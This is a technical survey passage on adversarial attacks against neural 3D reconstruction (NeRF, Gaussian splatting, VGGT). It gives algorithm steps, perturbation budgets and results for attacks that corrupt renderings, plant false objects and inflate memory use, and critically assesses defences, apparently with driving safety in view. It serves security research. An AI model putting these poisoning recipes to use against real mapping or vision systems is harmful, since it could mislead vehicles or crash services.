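Projected gradient descent (PGD) works almost the same way against feed-forward reconstruction networks as against segmentation networks, apart from the input and the attacker's goal. An attack on a segmentation network alters one photograph to corrupt its labels. A reconstruction network combines several photographs of a place, and the attacker usually wants the damage to appear in views that no camera took.

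### Using the clean rendering as the right answer

*NeRFool* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such attack on generalizable NeRFs, the NeRF literature's term for feed-forward reconstruction networks. These networks take a few photographs, called source views, and their camera positions. To render a pixel, the software projects points along a ray into each source view and collects the image features there. The network turns each point's features into a density and a colour, and the usual NeRF sum along the ray gives the pixel. The source views therefore affect every point on every ray.

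The attacker needs a measure of error but rarely has a photograph taken from the viewpoint to be spoiled. NeRFool gets round this by treating the network's own rendering from unaltered views as correct:

1. Render the target viewpoint from the clean source views and keep the picture.
2. Add random noise within the budget ε to every source view.
3. Render the same viewpoint from the altered views.
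4. Compute the squared difference between the two renderings, and its gradient with respect to every pixel of every source view.
5. Change the source views in the direction that raises the difference, and clip each change to the budget.
6. Repeat from step 3, for 500 rounds in all.

Writing $\hat C(r;\cdot)$ for the colour rendered along ray $r$, $I_i$ for the source views and $\delta_i$ for the changes, the attack looks for

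$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{r}\left\|\hat C(r;\,I_1+\delta_1,\dots,I_n+\delta_n)-\hat C(r;\,I_1,\dots,I_n)\right\|_2^2$$

The attack needs a random start here because, with no perturbation, the two renderings are identical and both the squared difference and its gradient are zero.

Fu and colleagues mainly attacked IBRNet, a widely used generalizable NeRF. On LLFF, a set of eight real scenes such as a fern and a furnished room, IBRNet with four source views has a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 23.73 dB. At ε = 8/255, the attack lowers it to 13.30 dB. This makes the squared error about eleven times larger and raises the typical error per colour value from 17 to 55 on a 0–255 scale. Doubling ε to 16/255 lowers the PSNR by only another 1.3 dB.

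Two other networks held up somewhat better by this score. At ε = 8/255, GNT, which uses transformers, fell from 23.66 to 14.28, and MVSNeRF fell from 23.24 to 16.57. Fu and colleagues call MVSNeRF the most robust of the three and credit its accurate geometry, but their other scores don't support the ranking. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Under attack, it fell from about 0.78 to 0.36 for MVSNeRF and from about 0.78 to 0.53 for IBRNet.

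### Why density matters more than colour

The attack can corrupt the densities, the colours or both. To separate the effects, Fu and colleagues ran each network on clean and on altered views, then rendered images with the densities from one run and the colours from the other. The PSNR for two of the scenes was:

| Network and scene | Clean | Colours corrupted | Densities corrupted | Both corrupted |
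|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBRNet, room | 28.68 | 26.74 | 17.56 | 12.96 |
| IBRNet, fortress | 28.42 | 27.99 | 16.02 | 13.46 |
| MVSNeRF, room | 28.13 | 19.75 | 15.85 | 17.65 |
| MVSNeRF, fortress | 28.21 | 15.44 | 17.22 | 15.95 |

Corrupted colours barely affect IBRNet's results. Fu and colleagues suspect that this is because IBRNet blends the colours that the source views record for a point, rather than predicting a colour freely. If four views record a spot on a car door as 118, 120, 121 and 124, a weighted average of those values stays between 118 and 124 however badly the attack distorts the blending weights, and the attacker can shift each value by at most 8.

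Density has no such anchor. A wrong density changes which object the ray stops at. In the earlier example of a ray passing through mist, a car and a wall, lowering the car's opacity gave the pixel the wall's colour, even though every stored colour was still correct.

For MVSNeRF, which predicts colours directly, corrupted densities and corrupted colours did almost equal harm on average. Density mattered more in the room scene, where objects lie at very different distances, and colour mattered more in the fortress scene, which is one object on a table. A street is more like the room, with a kerb two metres away and a junction at a hundred, so corrupted densities would probably do more harm there too. They are also worse for driving because density determines the estimated distance. Fu and colleagues show visibly broken depth images but report no numerical depth errors.

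### Why more source views did not help

One would expect additional photographs to help, since they let the network check one view against another. On clean images they do. Under attack, IBRNet's results on LLFF at ε = 8/255 were:

| Source views | PSNR, clean | PSNR, attacked | SSIM, clean | SSIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.73 | 13.30 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 24.52 | 13.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
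| 10 | 25.13 | 12.86 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

With ten views, the clean PSNR is higher and the attacked PSNR is slightly lower. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker altering every view, so each additional photograph gives the attacker more pixels to change. Because NeRFool computes all the perturbations together, it can make the altered views consistent with the same error.

They also conclude that relying on more views makes the network more vulnerable, which overstates the evidence. SSIM under attack improved with more views. On a set of synthetic objects, PSNR under attack rose from 12.57 with four views to 14.58 with six, then fell to its lowest value with ten. It seems safer to say that extra views offer little protection when the attacker controls all of them.

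Fine-tuning IBRNet on a particular scene didn't help against the attack either. On the fortress scene, it raised PSNR on clean images from 28.42 to 30.64 but lowered PSNR under attack from 13.46 to 12.71. Fu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

### Spoiling every viewpoint with the same photographs

The attack described so far targets one viewpoint, but an attacker who uploads altered photographs can't know which viewpoint someone will later render. NeRFool's perturbations have little effect on views they weren't computed for. When they were computed for a view near the centre of each scene, IBRNet rendered other views at 23.36 dB, compared with 23.73 dB with no attack. This is because the rays of the target view cross only some of the scene's points, and the attack doesn't affect the rest.

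NeRFool+ fixes this with two additions. In every round, it picks two known camera positions at random and creates a target view between them, moving the position along a straight line and turning the camera smoothly from one direction to the other. Over many rounds, the rays cover much more of the scene. The second addition attacks the geometry directly. A pretrained depth network estimates depth from the clean rendering, and NeRFool+ maximises the gap between this estimate and the depth that the attacked network renders.

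With one fixed set of four altered photographs per scene, NeRFool+ lowered the average PSNR on LLFF to about 13.7 dB for IBRNet, 14.2 dB for GNT and 16.1 dB for MVSNeRF. NeRFool achieved similar results when it could tailor the perturbations to each view. Views at the edge of the sampled range were harder to degrade because fewer of the synthetic rays pass through that region. The depth term helps most there, and on the fern scene it lowered PSNR by a further 1.92 dB.

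### Training against the attack

Fu and colleagues also tried adversarial training. When they pretrained GNT on altered source views, its PSNR under attack on the fortress scene rose from 14.62 to 25.01 dB, while its PSNR on clean images fell from 29.08 to 28.14 dB. Across the four scenes they report, clean PSNR fell by 0.4 to 2.2 dB.

Adversarial training during the adaptation to a single scene looked better still. Averaged over the eight LLFF scenes, the PSNR was:

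| Network and adaptation | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| IBRNet, ordinary | 26.0 | 12.6 |
| IBRNet, adversarial | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| GNT, ordinary | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| GNT, adversarial | 27.7 | 26.9 |

The adversarially adapted networks lose less than one decibel under attack, and GNT renders clean views slightly better in seven of the eight scenes. Fu and colleagues think the altered images act as extra training data and reduce overfitting.

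These figures may overstate robustness, as did those for the early robust segmentation networks, which stronger attacks later brought to zero. Fu and colleagues tested the defended networks with no attack stronger than NeRFool. The adapted networks had also trained on the scene they rendered, so they may rely less on the altered photographs. Adaptation requires trustworthy photographs of the scene, which could be used to reconstruct it directly. It also gives up the speed that makes a one-pass network attractive. Adversarial pretraining avoids both problems, but its protection was weaker.

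### A chosen false scene

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Generalizable Neural Radiance Fields*, Horváth and Józsa (2023) object that NeRFool produces renderings full of coloured debris, which would alert any engineer who looked at them. They aim instead for false renderings that look believable. They rendered views with IBRNet and edited them by hand, changing the shape of a fern in one scene, painting background over part of the orchids in another, and adding an object to a room in a third. They then altered the source views until IBRNet rendered something close to the edited picture. The loss covers the whole image because the unedited areas would otherwise deteriorate and reveal the attack.

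The attack worked with small changes to all ten source views. It ran for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Horváth and Józsa tested an attacker who can alter only some of the photographs. They varied the number of altered views and measured the average pixel distance between the rendering and the edited target, over ten scenes with ten runs each. They count the attack as successful below 0.015 and as a failure above 0.020. The distance was 0.011 with all ten views altered, 0.016 with four, and 0.022 with two. They conclude that the attacker needs to alter most of the views. Unaltered photographs therefore protect the reconstruction, which is consistent with the findings of Fu and colleagues, whose attacker altered every photograph.

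The thresholds are only a rule of thumb. Each edit covers a small part of the picture, so even a rendering that contains none of the edit has a fairly low average distance. The score also doesn't measure how convincing a false object looks.

Horváth and Józsa also tried patches, small squares in which the attacker can set the pixels to any value. They report that patches of 10 by 10 pixels or more usually work, and that patching four views out of ten is enough. But in their table, four views with 20 by 20 patches gave a distance of 0.017, which falls between their thresholds for success and failure, while patching all ten gave 0.011. The patches could also change parts of the scene some way away from them, which would matter if such patches could be printed.

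But these patches could not be printed as a single sticker. Horváth and Józsa computed a different pattern for every view and placed it at the centre of the photograph, wherever the camera stood. A real sticker would move across the image as the camera moved, and its pattern would change only with perspective and light. They acknowledge both differences. They also did not examine the depth maps, so a false object in the rendering may have no matching shape in the geometry.

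### Another measure of size

All these low-intensity attacks limit the change to each pixel value. Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*, propose to limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k\delta_k^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Here the sum runs over every pixel value $k$. An attacker may change a few values a lot or many values a little, as long as the total stays within the budget. Budgets measured this way are not comparable with the earlier ones. For example, a colour photograph of 1,000 by 750 pixels has 2.25 million values, so changing each by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of 8 × √2,250,000 = 12,000.

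Meng and colleagues' attack, IL2-NeRF, takes 1,000 steps and combines eight loss terms that cover colour and density. Against IBRNet with four source views on LLFF, it lowered the average PSNR to 21.9 at ε = 8, 15.9 at ε = 64 and 12.2 at ε = 256. NeRFool, at its usual budget of 8, lowered it to 12.6. At ε = 256, IL2-NeRF also did slightly more damage than NeRFool on two datasets of single objects, which Meng and colleagues take as proof that Euclidean attacks can surpass per-pixel attacks.

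IL2-NeRF clearly damages the renderings, but the results don't establish whether it does so with smaller changes to the input than NeRFool. The algorithm as printed clips each pixel value separately to between −ε and ε, so ε is in effect a per-pixel limit. If ε is measured in colour levels, a limit of 256 would allow any change to a pixel. Meng and colleagues offer a table of Euclidean distances as evidence that the perturbation is small, but the table compares the original photographs with the network's output, so it doesn't measure how much the attack changed the input. The strength of the attack also depends on the step size. At ε = 128, making the steps a tenth as long lowered the average PSNR from 13.9 to 10.5, a larger drop than doubling ε produced.

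### Attacking a Gaussian network by queries alone

NeRFool and its successors need the network's gradients, which an attacker can't compute without its weights. A company that sells reconstruction as an online service would keep those weights private. Newer work has also largely replaced NeRF with Gaussian splatting. AdvSplat, by Qiao and colleagues, addresses both problems. It attacks three feed-forward Gaussian networks: DepthSplat, which needs the camera positions, and NoPoSplat and AnySplat, which don't. Each network receives two photographs, and AdvSplat alters both.

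Qiao and colleagues used access to the networks' weights to run 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. On RE10K, one of the two common benchmarks of indoor and outdoor scenes they used, PSNR fell from 21.09 to 6.82 dB for DepthSplat, from 22.50 to 8.82 for NoPoSplat and from 18.94 to 10.20 for AnySplat. The figures for NoPoSplat and AnySplat combine damage to the reconstructed scene with errors in viewpoint. These networks set their own coordinate system, and the attack can shift it, so the renderer may show the scene from the wrong place. This lowers PSNR even where the objects themselves are intact.

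Without the weights, the attacker has to rely on queries, and the difficulty is the number of possible changes. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and testing them one by one would take forever. AdvSplat reduces the number by working with frequencies:

1. Divide each photograph into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 wave patterns of different fineness, each with a strength.
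3. Search for changes only among the 9 coarsest patterns.
4. Convert the result back into pixels and clip the changes to the budget.

For the photograph above, this leaves 27,648 numbers to search, about a seventh of the original.

Qiao and colleagues use two search methods. The first estimates a gradient by drawing a random change $u$ and submitting the images twice, once with a small multiple of $u$ added and once with it subtracted. The difference in loss (the mismatch between renderings and submitted photographs) shows whether $u$ points in a harmful direction, and averaging over 40 such pairs gives an approximate gradient for one PGD step. The second is an evolution strategy that draws 40 random changes, keeps the 20 that do the most damage, and draws the next 40 from a distribution shifted towards them.

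They score the results partly by LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a neural network's features, where higher means less alike. On RE10K at ε = 8/255 it was:

| Network | Clean | Queries, estimated gradient | Queries, evolution strategy | PGD with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthSplat | 0.228 | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.594 |
| NoPoSplat | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| AnySplat | 0.271 | 0.588 | 0.561 | 0.658 |

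Keeping DepthSplat's weights secret gives it almost no protection by this measure. NoPoSplat is more robust to attacks that use an estimated gradient, and Qiao and colleagues attribute this to its larger capacity and mixed training data.

Each attack runs for 10,000 rounds. With two queries for each of 40 random changes per round, an attack on one pair of photographs requires 800,000 reconstructions, which take 22 hours at a tenth of a second each. The evolution strategy needs 400,000. Qiao and colleagues call the method query-efficient, which is true compared with a search over raw pixels, but any service that counts its requests would notice hundreds of thousands of near-identical ones from the same customer.

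The size of the change the attack needs depends on the scene. In tests on a single RE10K scene with DepthSplat and the estimated gradient, PSNR fell from 23.65 at ε = 2/255 to 5.96 at 4/255 and 4.38 at 8/255. It then rose to 7.20 at 16/255, although the renderings were worse, because the attack had turned them almost entirely white. The original scene contained many near-white surfaces, so these blank renderings scored better than those from the weaker attack, which had black artefacts.

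Transfer between networks, which would avoid queries altogether, worked poorly. Qiao and colleagues tried every pairing of their three networks on RE10K, and no pairing lowered the victim's PSNR by more than about 1.1 dB. The damage was larger in LPIPS, which rose from 0.228 to 0.406 for DepthSplat when the perturbation came from NoPoSplat, but the renderings still looked much the same. They conclude that transfer attacks are infeasible for these networks, which seems too strong given that they tested only three networks and used a plain PGD attack that was not designed to transfer. In segmentation, transfer worked well between networks with the same backbone and training data, and Qiao and colleagues did not test a comparable pair.

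Their claim to be first in attacking feed-forward Gaussian networks also needs qualifying. *Geometry Cloak* (2024) had already perturbed single photographs so that Triplane Gaussian Splatting, a one-pass network, failed to reconstruct them. The method was meant to protect copyright. A photographer alters a picture before publishing it, and anyone who tries to turn it into a 3D model gets a watermark pattern instead. The perturbation targets the features that encode geometry, which Fu and colleagues had already found to be a weakness in IBRNet.

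### A network that produces the perturbations

*Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Geometry Cloak*, attacks VGGT, a network that takes one or many photographs and returns camera positions, depth maps and a cloud of 3D points in a single pass. These outputs are closer to what a planner uses than a rendered picture is. The attacker trains a second network, MVAP-G, which takes all the photographs of a scene as input and outputs a perturbation for each of them at once.

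Training adjusts MVAP-G's weights to reduce the average distance from the origin of the points that VGGT reconstructs from the altered photographs, so that the scene collapses towards a single point. A further loss term penalises visible changes. Training requires gradients through VGGT, and therefore access to VGGT's weights. Once trained, MVAP-G no longer needs VGGT, so it is easy to mistake for a black-box attack.

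Song and colleagues compared the point clouds that VGGT produced before and after each attack by Chamfer distance, which pairs every point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud and averages the gaps. Higher means more damage. A selection of their results:

| Test set and number of views | Random noise | Universal pattern | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | MVAP-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
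| ImageNet, 1 | 0.505 | 0.556 | 1.349 | 1.584 | 1.611 |
| LLFF, 1 | 0.912 | 0.940 | 1.841 | 1.842 | 1.975 |
| LLFF, 8 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1.803 | 1.817 | 1.857 |
| LLFF, 25 | 0.982 | 1.043 | 1.834 | 1.925 | 1.910 |
| CO3D, 8 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.890 | 1.958 | 2.011 |
| CO3D, 25 | 0.672 | 0.659 | 1.913 | 2.00 | 2.047 |

The universal pattern, one fixed perturbation for every scene, did hardly more damage than random noise. MVAP-G did two to three times as much damage as noise and slightly more than 20 steps of PGD. PGD did more damage with 25 views on LLFF, although Song and colleagues write that MVAP-G is stronger in every configuration. Twenty steps is also a weak baseline, since researchers now use 300 to attack segmentation.

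The paper describes the effect of random noise as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.98, half of what the best attack achieved. In its step-by-step example of PGD, the distance starts at 0.02. Either VGGT is fairly sensitive to ordinary noise or the measure jumps at the slightest disturbance. The distance probably also has a ceiling, because once every point sits near the origin, it can't grow much beyond the size of the original scene. This may be why PGD and MVAP-G reach such similar distances. None of these values can be converted into metres.

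MVAP-G's main advantage is speed. It takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, whereas PGD takes 25 to 200 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in 500 milliseconds, so delay, which rules out a 300-step attack on live camera frames, is no longer much of an obstacle. MVAP-G must first be trained for about 20 days on one consumer graphics card. The altered photographs have a PSNR of 29.8 dB against the originals, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 colour levels, so the perturbations are not unusually faint.

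MVAP-G exchanges information between the photographs to keep their perturbations consistent, and the attack stayed strong as the number of views grew. When Song and colleagues removed this exchange, adding views weakened the attack, and with 32 views VGGT recovered fragments of recognisable geometry. The full attack also degraded VGGT's depth maps and camera positions, although MVAP-G had been trained only on the point cloud. All of VGGT's outputs depend on the same internal features, so a car that compared its depth map with its point cloud would be comparing two outputs affected by the same error.

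### What scenes, and whose photographs

Nobody in this line of work evaluated an attack on driving scenes:

| Attack | Networks | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| NeRFool, NeRFool+ | IBRNet, MVSNeRF, GNT | LLFF; for NeRFool also synthetic objects and DeepVoxels objects |
| Chosen false scenes (2023) | IBRNet | Ten scenes, with examples from LLFF |
| IL2-NeRF | IBRNet, GNT | LLFF, synthetic objects, DeepVoxels objects |
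| AdvSplat | DepthSplat, NoPoSplat, AnySplat | RE10K, DL3DV |
| MVAP-G | VGGT | COCO and ImageNet photographs, LLFF, CO3D objects |

MVAP-G comes closest to covering driving because its training data included Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving videos, but its tests did not. Street scenes have moving traffic and cameras that mostly travel straight ahead, so the size of these effects on the road is unknown. The networks seem unlikely to be immune there.

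It is harder to explain who could alter every input view. Fu and colleagues note that source views often come from the internet or from third parties, and give the example of a tourist attraction reconstructed from other people's pictures. Qiao and colleagues consider the same kind of attacker. Horváth and Józsa describe events where many users, or several autonomous robots, upload to a common collection.

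This is plausible for a tourist attraction if the attacker's pictures dominate the collection. The perturbations would also have to survive resizing and compression. AdvSplat's coarse patterns might survive better than most, since JPEG compression uses the same 8 by 8 blocks and tends to preserve coarse patterns best.

A car that reconstructs the street ahead uses photographs its own cameras took a fraction of a second earlier. Altering them all requires access to the car's computer, and an attacker with that access could simply send false braking commands. The third-party argument applies better to engineers who buy street imagery from a supplier, or to a map built by a fleet of cars. A dishonest supplier could alter every view of a place. An attacker with one car in a fleet would contribute only a few of the photographs of a busy street, and Horváth and Józsa's results suggest that this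 would usually not be enough. On a quiet road, that car might be the only source.

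## Poisoned images in reconstruction fitted to one scene

Poisoning the photographs used to fit a scene is harder to compute than attacking a one-pass network, because the result depends on how the fitting process responds to the altered images. Several attacks avoid this difficulty by giving the attacker access to more than the photographs, which matters a lot when judging who could carry them out.

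### An attack with a fit inside it

Write $x_k$ for the photograph taken from camera position $p_k$, $\delta_k$ for the attacker's change to it, and $R(S,p)$ for the picture that the renderer makes of scene $S$ from position $p$. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} A(S^*)\quad\text{where}\quad S^*=\arg\min_S\sum_k L\big(R(S,p_k),\,x_k+\delta_k\big)$$

The second expression is the victim's ordinary fit, which finds the scene whose renderings best match the given photographs. The first is the attacker's problem, where $A$ scores the finished scene, for instance by how clearly a false object shows in it or how much memory the fit used. Together, the two expressions form a two-level, or bi-level, problem.

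Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires the gradient of $A$ with respect to each pixel. In a one-pass network, a single backward pass computes it. Here each pixel affects $A$ through the whole fit, which takes 30,000 steps in a standard 3DGS run and can take 200,000 for a NeRF. Backpropagating through every step is impractical, and 3DGS also adds and deletes Gaussians during the fit, which are discrete changes with no gradient. Attackers therefore approximate, usually by keeping their own copy of the scene and alternating between improving the attack and imitating the victim's fit. This relies on the copy staying close to the victim's eventual reconstruction.

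### A false view from one position

*IPA-NeRF* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plants a picture that appears only from one chosen camera position. The attack runs inside the victim's training:

1. Copy the NeRF in its current state.
2. Train the copy for 10 steps towards the false picture at the chosen position, and towards normal pictures at neighbouring positions 13 and 15 degrees away.
3. Render the copy from the positions of the training photographs, and clip each rendering so that no pixel value differs from the original photograph by more than 32 levels out of 255.
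4. Train the victim's NeRF for 200 steps on these renderings, leaving out the chosen position.
5. Repeat 1,000 times.

The victim's NeRF never trains on the false picture itself. It learns it from small changes spread over the other photographs.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on eight computer-generated objects with 100 training images each. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was:

| Planted picture | Chosen position, against the false picture | Unseen positions, against the true scene | Neighbouring positions, against a clean NeRF |
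|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.79 | – |
| Earth | 25.08 | 26.89 | 22.37 |
| Starry | 19.27 | 26.10 | 19.41 |

The attack reproduces the Earth picture well but the busier "Starry" picture poorly. With the Earth picture, the squared error at unseen positions roughly doubles, although Jiang and colleagues write that the attack leaves other views unaffected. Neighbouring views are even worse, even though the attack trains on them specifically to keep them normal. An engineer who moved the virtual camera slowly past the chosen position would probably notice something odd.

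A budget of 32 levels is four times the usual one for segmentation. On one object, cutting the budget to 8 lowered the PSNR of the planted picture only from 25.24 to 23.95, so a smaller budget seems to be enough. Jiang and colleagues also planted pictures in photographed scenes, using the faster NeRF variants Nerfacto and Instant-NGP. In a real road scene, they changed a sign from "no passing" to "no parking". They show these results as images, without scores.

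The poisoned images change 1,000 times during the fit, each time in response to the NeRF's current weights. An attacker who controls the training software could make these changes, but one who only supplies photographs could not. The conference paper reports no test of whether the final images would plant the picture in a NeRF trained from scratch, which is what a dishonest supplier would need them to do. It also tests no defence, though it suggests random smoothing or adding privacy-protecting noise to the photographs.

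### Why Gaussian splatting resisted, and what got past it

In *StealthAttack*, Ke, Xie and colleagues (2025) adapted IPA-NeRF to 3DGS and tested it on seven scenes from Mip-NeRF 360, a standard set of indoor and outdoor captures. The attack failed. The PSNR of the planted object was 13.23, compared with 13.21 without an attack. Pasting the object into the photograph from the chosen position did no better.

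They put this down to the way 3DGS enforces agreement between views. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose one photograph contains a false red object, and the fit tries to explain it with a Gaussian of opacity $\alpha$ hanging in empty space. Another $n$ cameras look through the same spot and record the grey wall behind it. If red and grey differ by $d$, the total squared error is

$$(1-\alpha)^2d^2+n\,\alpha^2d^2$$

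which is smallest at $\alpha=1/(1+n)$. With 99 other cameras the best opacity is 0.01, so the object all but vanishes, and 3DGS then deletes Gaussians whose opacity falls too low. With no other cameras the best opacity is 1, and the object stays. (A real Gaussian can also change colour with viewing direction, which gives an attacker a little more room.)

To make a false object appear from one chosen camera, the attacker has to find places that the other cameras don't see. Ke and colleagues first fit a clean scene and estimate how densely Gaussians fill each part of it. They then cast a ray from the chosen camera through every pixel of the false object and place a new Gaussian at the emptiest point on that ray in front of the surface. Such points tend to lie outside the other cameras' field of view or behind something that blocks it. The victim's fit starts from a point cloud that includes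 these added Gaussians. Ke and colleagues also add random noise to all the other photographs so that those views agree less with one another early in the fit. The noise is strong at first and fades to nothing by the end.

They count an attack as successful if the planted object reaches a PSNR above 25 and the other views lose no more than 3 dB. On the seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes:

| What the attacker changes | Planted object, PSNR | Other views, PSNR | Successes |
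|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph at the chosen position | 13.22 | 29.46 | 0 of 7 |
| That photograph and noise on the others | 13.31 | 27.79 | 0 of 7 |
| That photograph and the starting points | 26.01 | 29.40 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.04 | 27.76 | 7 of 7 |

Access to the starting points accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. The noise makes the attack succeed in one more scene and lowers the quality of the other views by about 1.6 dB. Without access to the starting points, the attack fails in every scene, so "poisoned images" is a loose description of it. An attacker would have to tamper with the camera calibration that produces these points, or with the files it outputs.

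The attack mainly affects views close to the chosen one. In one kitchen scene, most of its effect was within five degrees, whereas IPA-NeRF spoiled most angles up to 20 degrees away. The attack also works better where the other cameras cover the scene less thoroughly. On scenes with irregular camera paths, the planted object averaged 29.94 dB at the least covered positions and 17.53 dB at the best covered. On Tanks and Temples, another standard dataset, the average was 21.33 dB, below Ke and colleagues' own threshold for success. A survey car that drives down a street once probably leaves more gaps in coverage than a photographer who walks round a garden table, but consecutive frames from a car overlap heavily, which makes the attack harder.

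The comparison with NeRF is less clear-cut than it looks. IPA-NeRF also did badly against Nerfacto and Instant-NGP in these tests, reaching only 16.00 and 17.60 dB. Ke and colleagues ran it for 15,000 training steps and constrained the neighbouring views, while Jiang and colleagues used 30,000 steps without that constraint on the same kind of scene. Part of the apparent robustness of 3DGS may therefore come from real scenes being harder to attack than isolated objects.

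Ke and colleagues did not test a defence, but their measurements suggest that engineers could readily spot the full attack by logging the number of Gaussians in each scene. The attack left scenes with 88% fewer Gaussians than normal, because the noise makes it harder for the fit to add them.

### Making the fit expensive

*Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targets the memory and time needed to fit a scene, rather than the scene's content. A NeRF has a fixed number of weights, but 3DGS adds Gaussians wherever the fit is poor, and each one takes more memory and time. Rough textures need more Gaussians.

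The number of Gaussians has no gradient, so Lu and colleagues maximise a stand-in. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|^2+|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|^2}$$

A blank wall has a roughness score of zero, and a fine chequerboard has a very high one. Adding roughness to each photograph separately works poorly because the patterns don't match between views, so the fit averages them out, as it did with the pasted object. Lu and colleagues avoid this by using a proxy scene. At each step they render one view of the proxy, roughen the rendering while keeping it within the allowed distance of the clean photograph, save it as the poisoned image, and adjust the proxy to match. Over many steps the proxy develops a consistent rough surface, which the poisoned photographs show from every side.

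At ε = 16/255, the effect on an ordinary 3DGS fit was:

| Scene | Gaussians, millions | Peak memory, GB | Fitting time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotdog (synthetic) | 0.19 → 1.15 | 3.3 → 29.7 | 9 → 17 |
| Room | 1.5 → 7.1 | 12.3 → 46.2 | 25 → 48 |
| Bicycle | 5.8 → 10.1 | 17.7 → 27.1 | 33 → 44 |
| Courthouse | 0.60 → 0.73 | 11.4 → 12.7 | 14 → 14 |

The first three scenes no longer fit on a 24 GB graphics card, so a service using such cards would crash. Memory use for the courthouse hardly changed. With no limit on changes to the photographs, memory for one synthetic scene rose from 3.7 to 81 GB, but the photographs were obviously damaged. Rendering also slows down, from 154 to 35 frames per second for the room.

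Of the attacks on fitted scenes described so far, this is the only one that someone who only supplies photographs could carry out. The attacker needs all the photographs of the scene but nothing from the victim's computer, since everything is prepared in advance. Lu and colleagues also tried the poisoned images, unadjusted, on Scaffold-GS, a more efficient variant of 3DGS. They present the result as success against an unknown system, which it is, but the effect was mild. At ε = 16/255 the number of Gaussians still rose by a factor of two to five, but for the two photographed scenes they highlight, memory rose by only 21 and 29% and fitting time by less than 10%.

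Lu and colleagues show that capping the number of Gaussians, an obvious defense, limits resource use but blurs the scene, because 3DGS can't separate the planted roughness from real detail and runs out of Gaussians for both.

### Filtering out the fine detail

In February 2026, Qiao, Lu and colleagues proposed a better defence in *DefenseSplat*. They used a wavelet transform to split clean and poisoned photographs into coarse and fine parts, then checked how well each part matched between neighbouring views. The poison disturbed the fine part far more than the coarse one, so their defence sets the fine part of every photograph to zero before the fit begins.

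With the simplest kind of wavelet, this amounts to replacing each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. If the poison has turned a plain patch of 128 into alternating columns of 120 and 136, the average is 128 again and the stripes are gone. During the fit, an extra penalty discourages long, thin Gaussians, which the software tends to create when it fits whatever false texture is left. The results on Tanks and Temples were:

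| Photographs | Defence | Gaussians, millions | Peak memory, GB | Fitting time, minutes | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 1.56 | 7.3 | 23 | 28.06 |
| Clean | Filter and penalty | 0.94 | 5.9 | 19 | 27.33 |
| Poisoned, 16/255 | None | 2.76 | 10.1 | 31 | 24.88 |
| Poisoned, 16/255 | Filter and penalty | 1.01 | 5.9 | 19 | 26.42 |

In the undefended row, Poison-splat also lowers picture quality by about 3 dB as a side effect. The defence removes all of the extra computing load and recovers about half of the lost quality. On clean photographs, it lowers quality by only 0.7 dB, but this removes fine detail, which in a street scene would include distant signs and the edges of lane markings.

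Against stronger poison, with perturbations of up to 64/255, the defence still reduced memory use from 12.4 to 7.0 GB, but image quality remained poor, with PSNR rising only from 15.55 to 19.38 dB.

Qiao and colleagues also report a test against an "adaptive" attack, a word that in security research normally means the attacker knows the defence and designs around it. Their version is Poison-splat with an extra term that keeps the poisoned images statistically closer to the clean ones, an idea taken from the 2025 paper *RemedyGS*, and nothing in it targets the filter. For the chair, one of two synthetic objects tested, the defence protected the server by cutting the number of Gaussians from 890,000 to 201,000, well below the 440,000 of a clean fit. The reconstruction was still degraded, with PSNR near 30 dB compared with 39 dB for a clean fit.

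An attacker who knew about the filter could use coarser patterns. Stripes two pixels wide that line up with the averaging blocks would pass through unchanged. They have half as many edges as one-pixel stripes, so they might force fewer extra Gaussians, and nobody seems to have measured how well the attack would still work. AdvSplat succeeded against one-pass networks with only coarse patterns, which suggests that an attacker may not need fine ones.

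### Fooling the network that looks at the renderings

A poisoned scene can also mislead a second network that takes its renderings as input. Jiang and colleagues describe their earlier attack, NeRFail, which does this to an image classifier. Gradients can't pass directly from a fitted NeRF's rendered views back to the training photographs, so NeRFail approximates them by working out which pixels in the photographs correspond to which points on the object. It then changes those pixels slightly, so that a NeRF trained on them produces views that look normal from many sides but that the classifier misclassifies. The changes are meant to be present in every view, unlike IPA-NeRF's planted picture. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeRFail computes the changes by repeated gradient-sign steps. The attacker therefore needs a classifier to take gradients from, as well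 as the training photographs.

Hull and colleagues' own attack needs neither. It starts from a finished 3DGS file, of the kind that people download from scene-sharing websites, often without the photographs behind it. Each Gaussian in such a file stores its colour as a smooth function of viewing direction, with nine coefficients for each of red, green and blue. This lets an attacker give an object one appearance from the front and a different one from above:

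1. Render the scene from many positions, and choose the range of angles from which the object should look wrong.
2. Have an image generator repaint about 25 of the renderings in that range, for example with the car's surface turned to grass.
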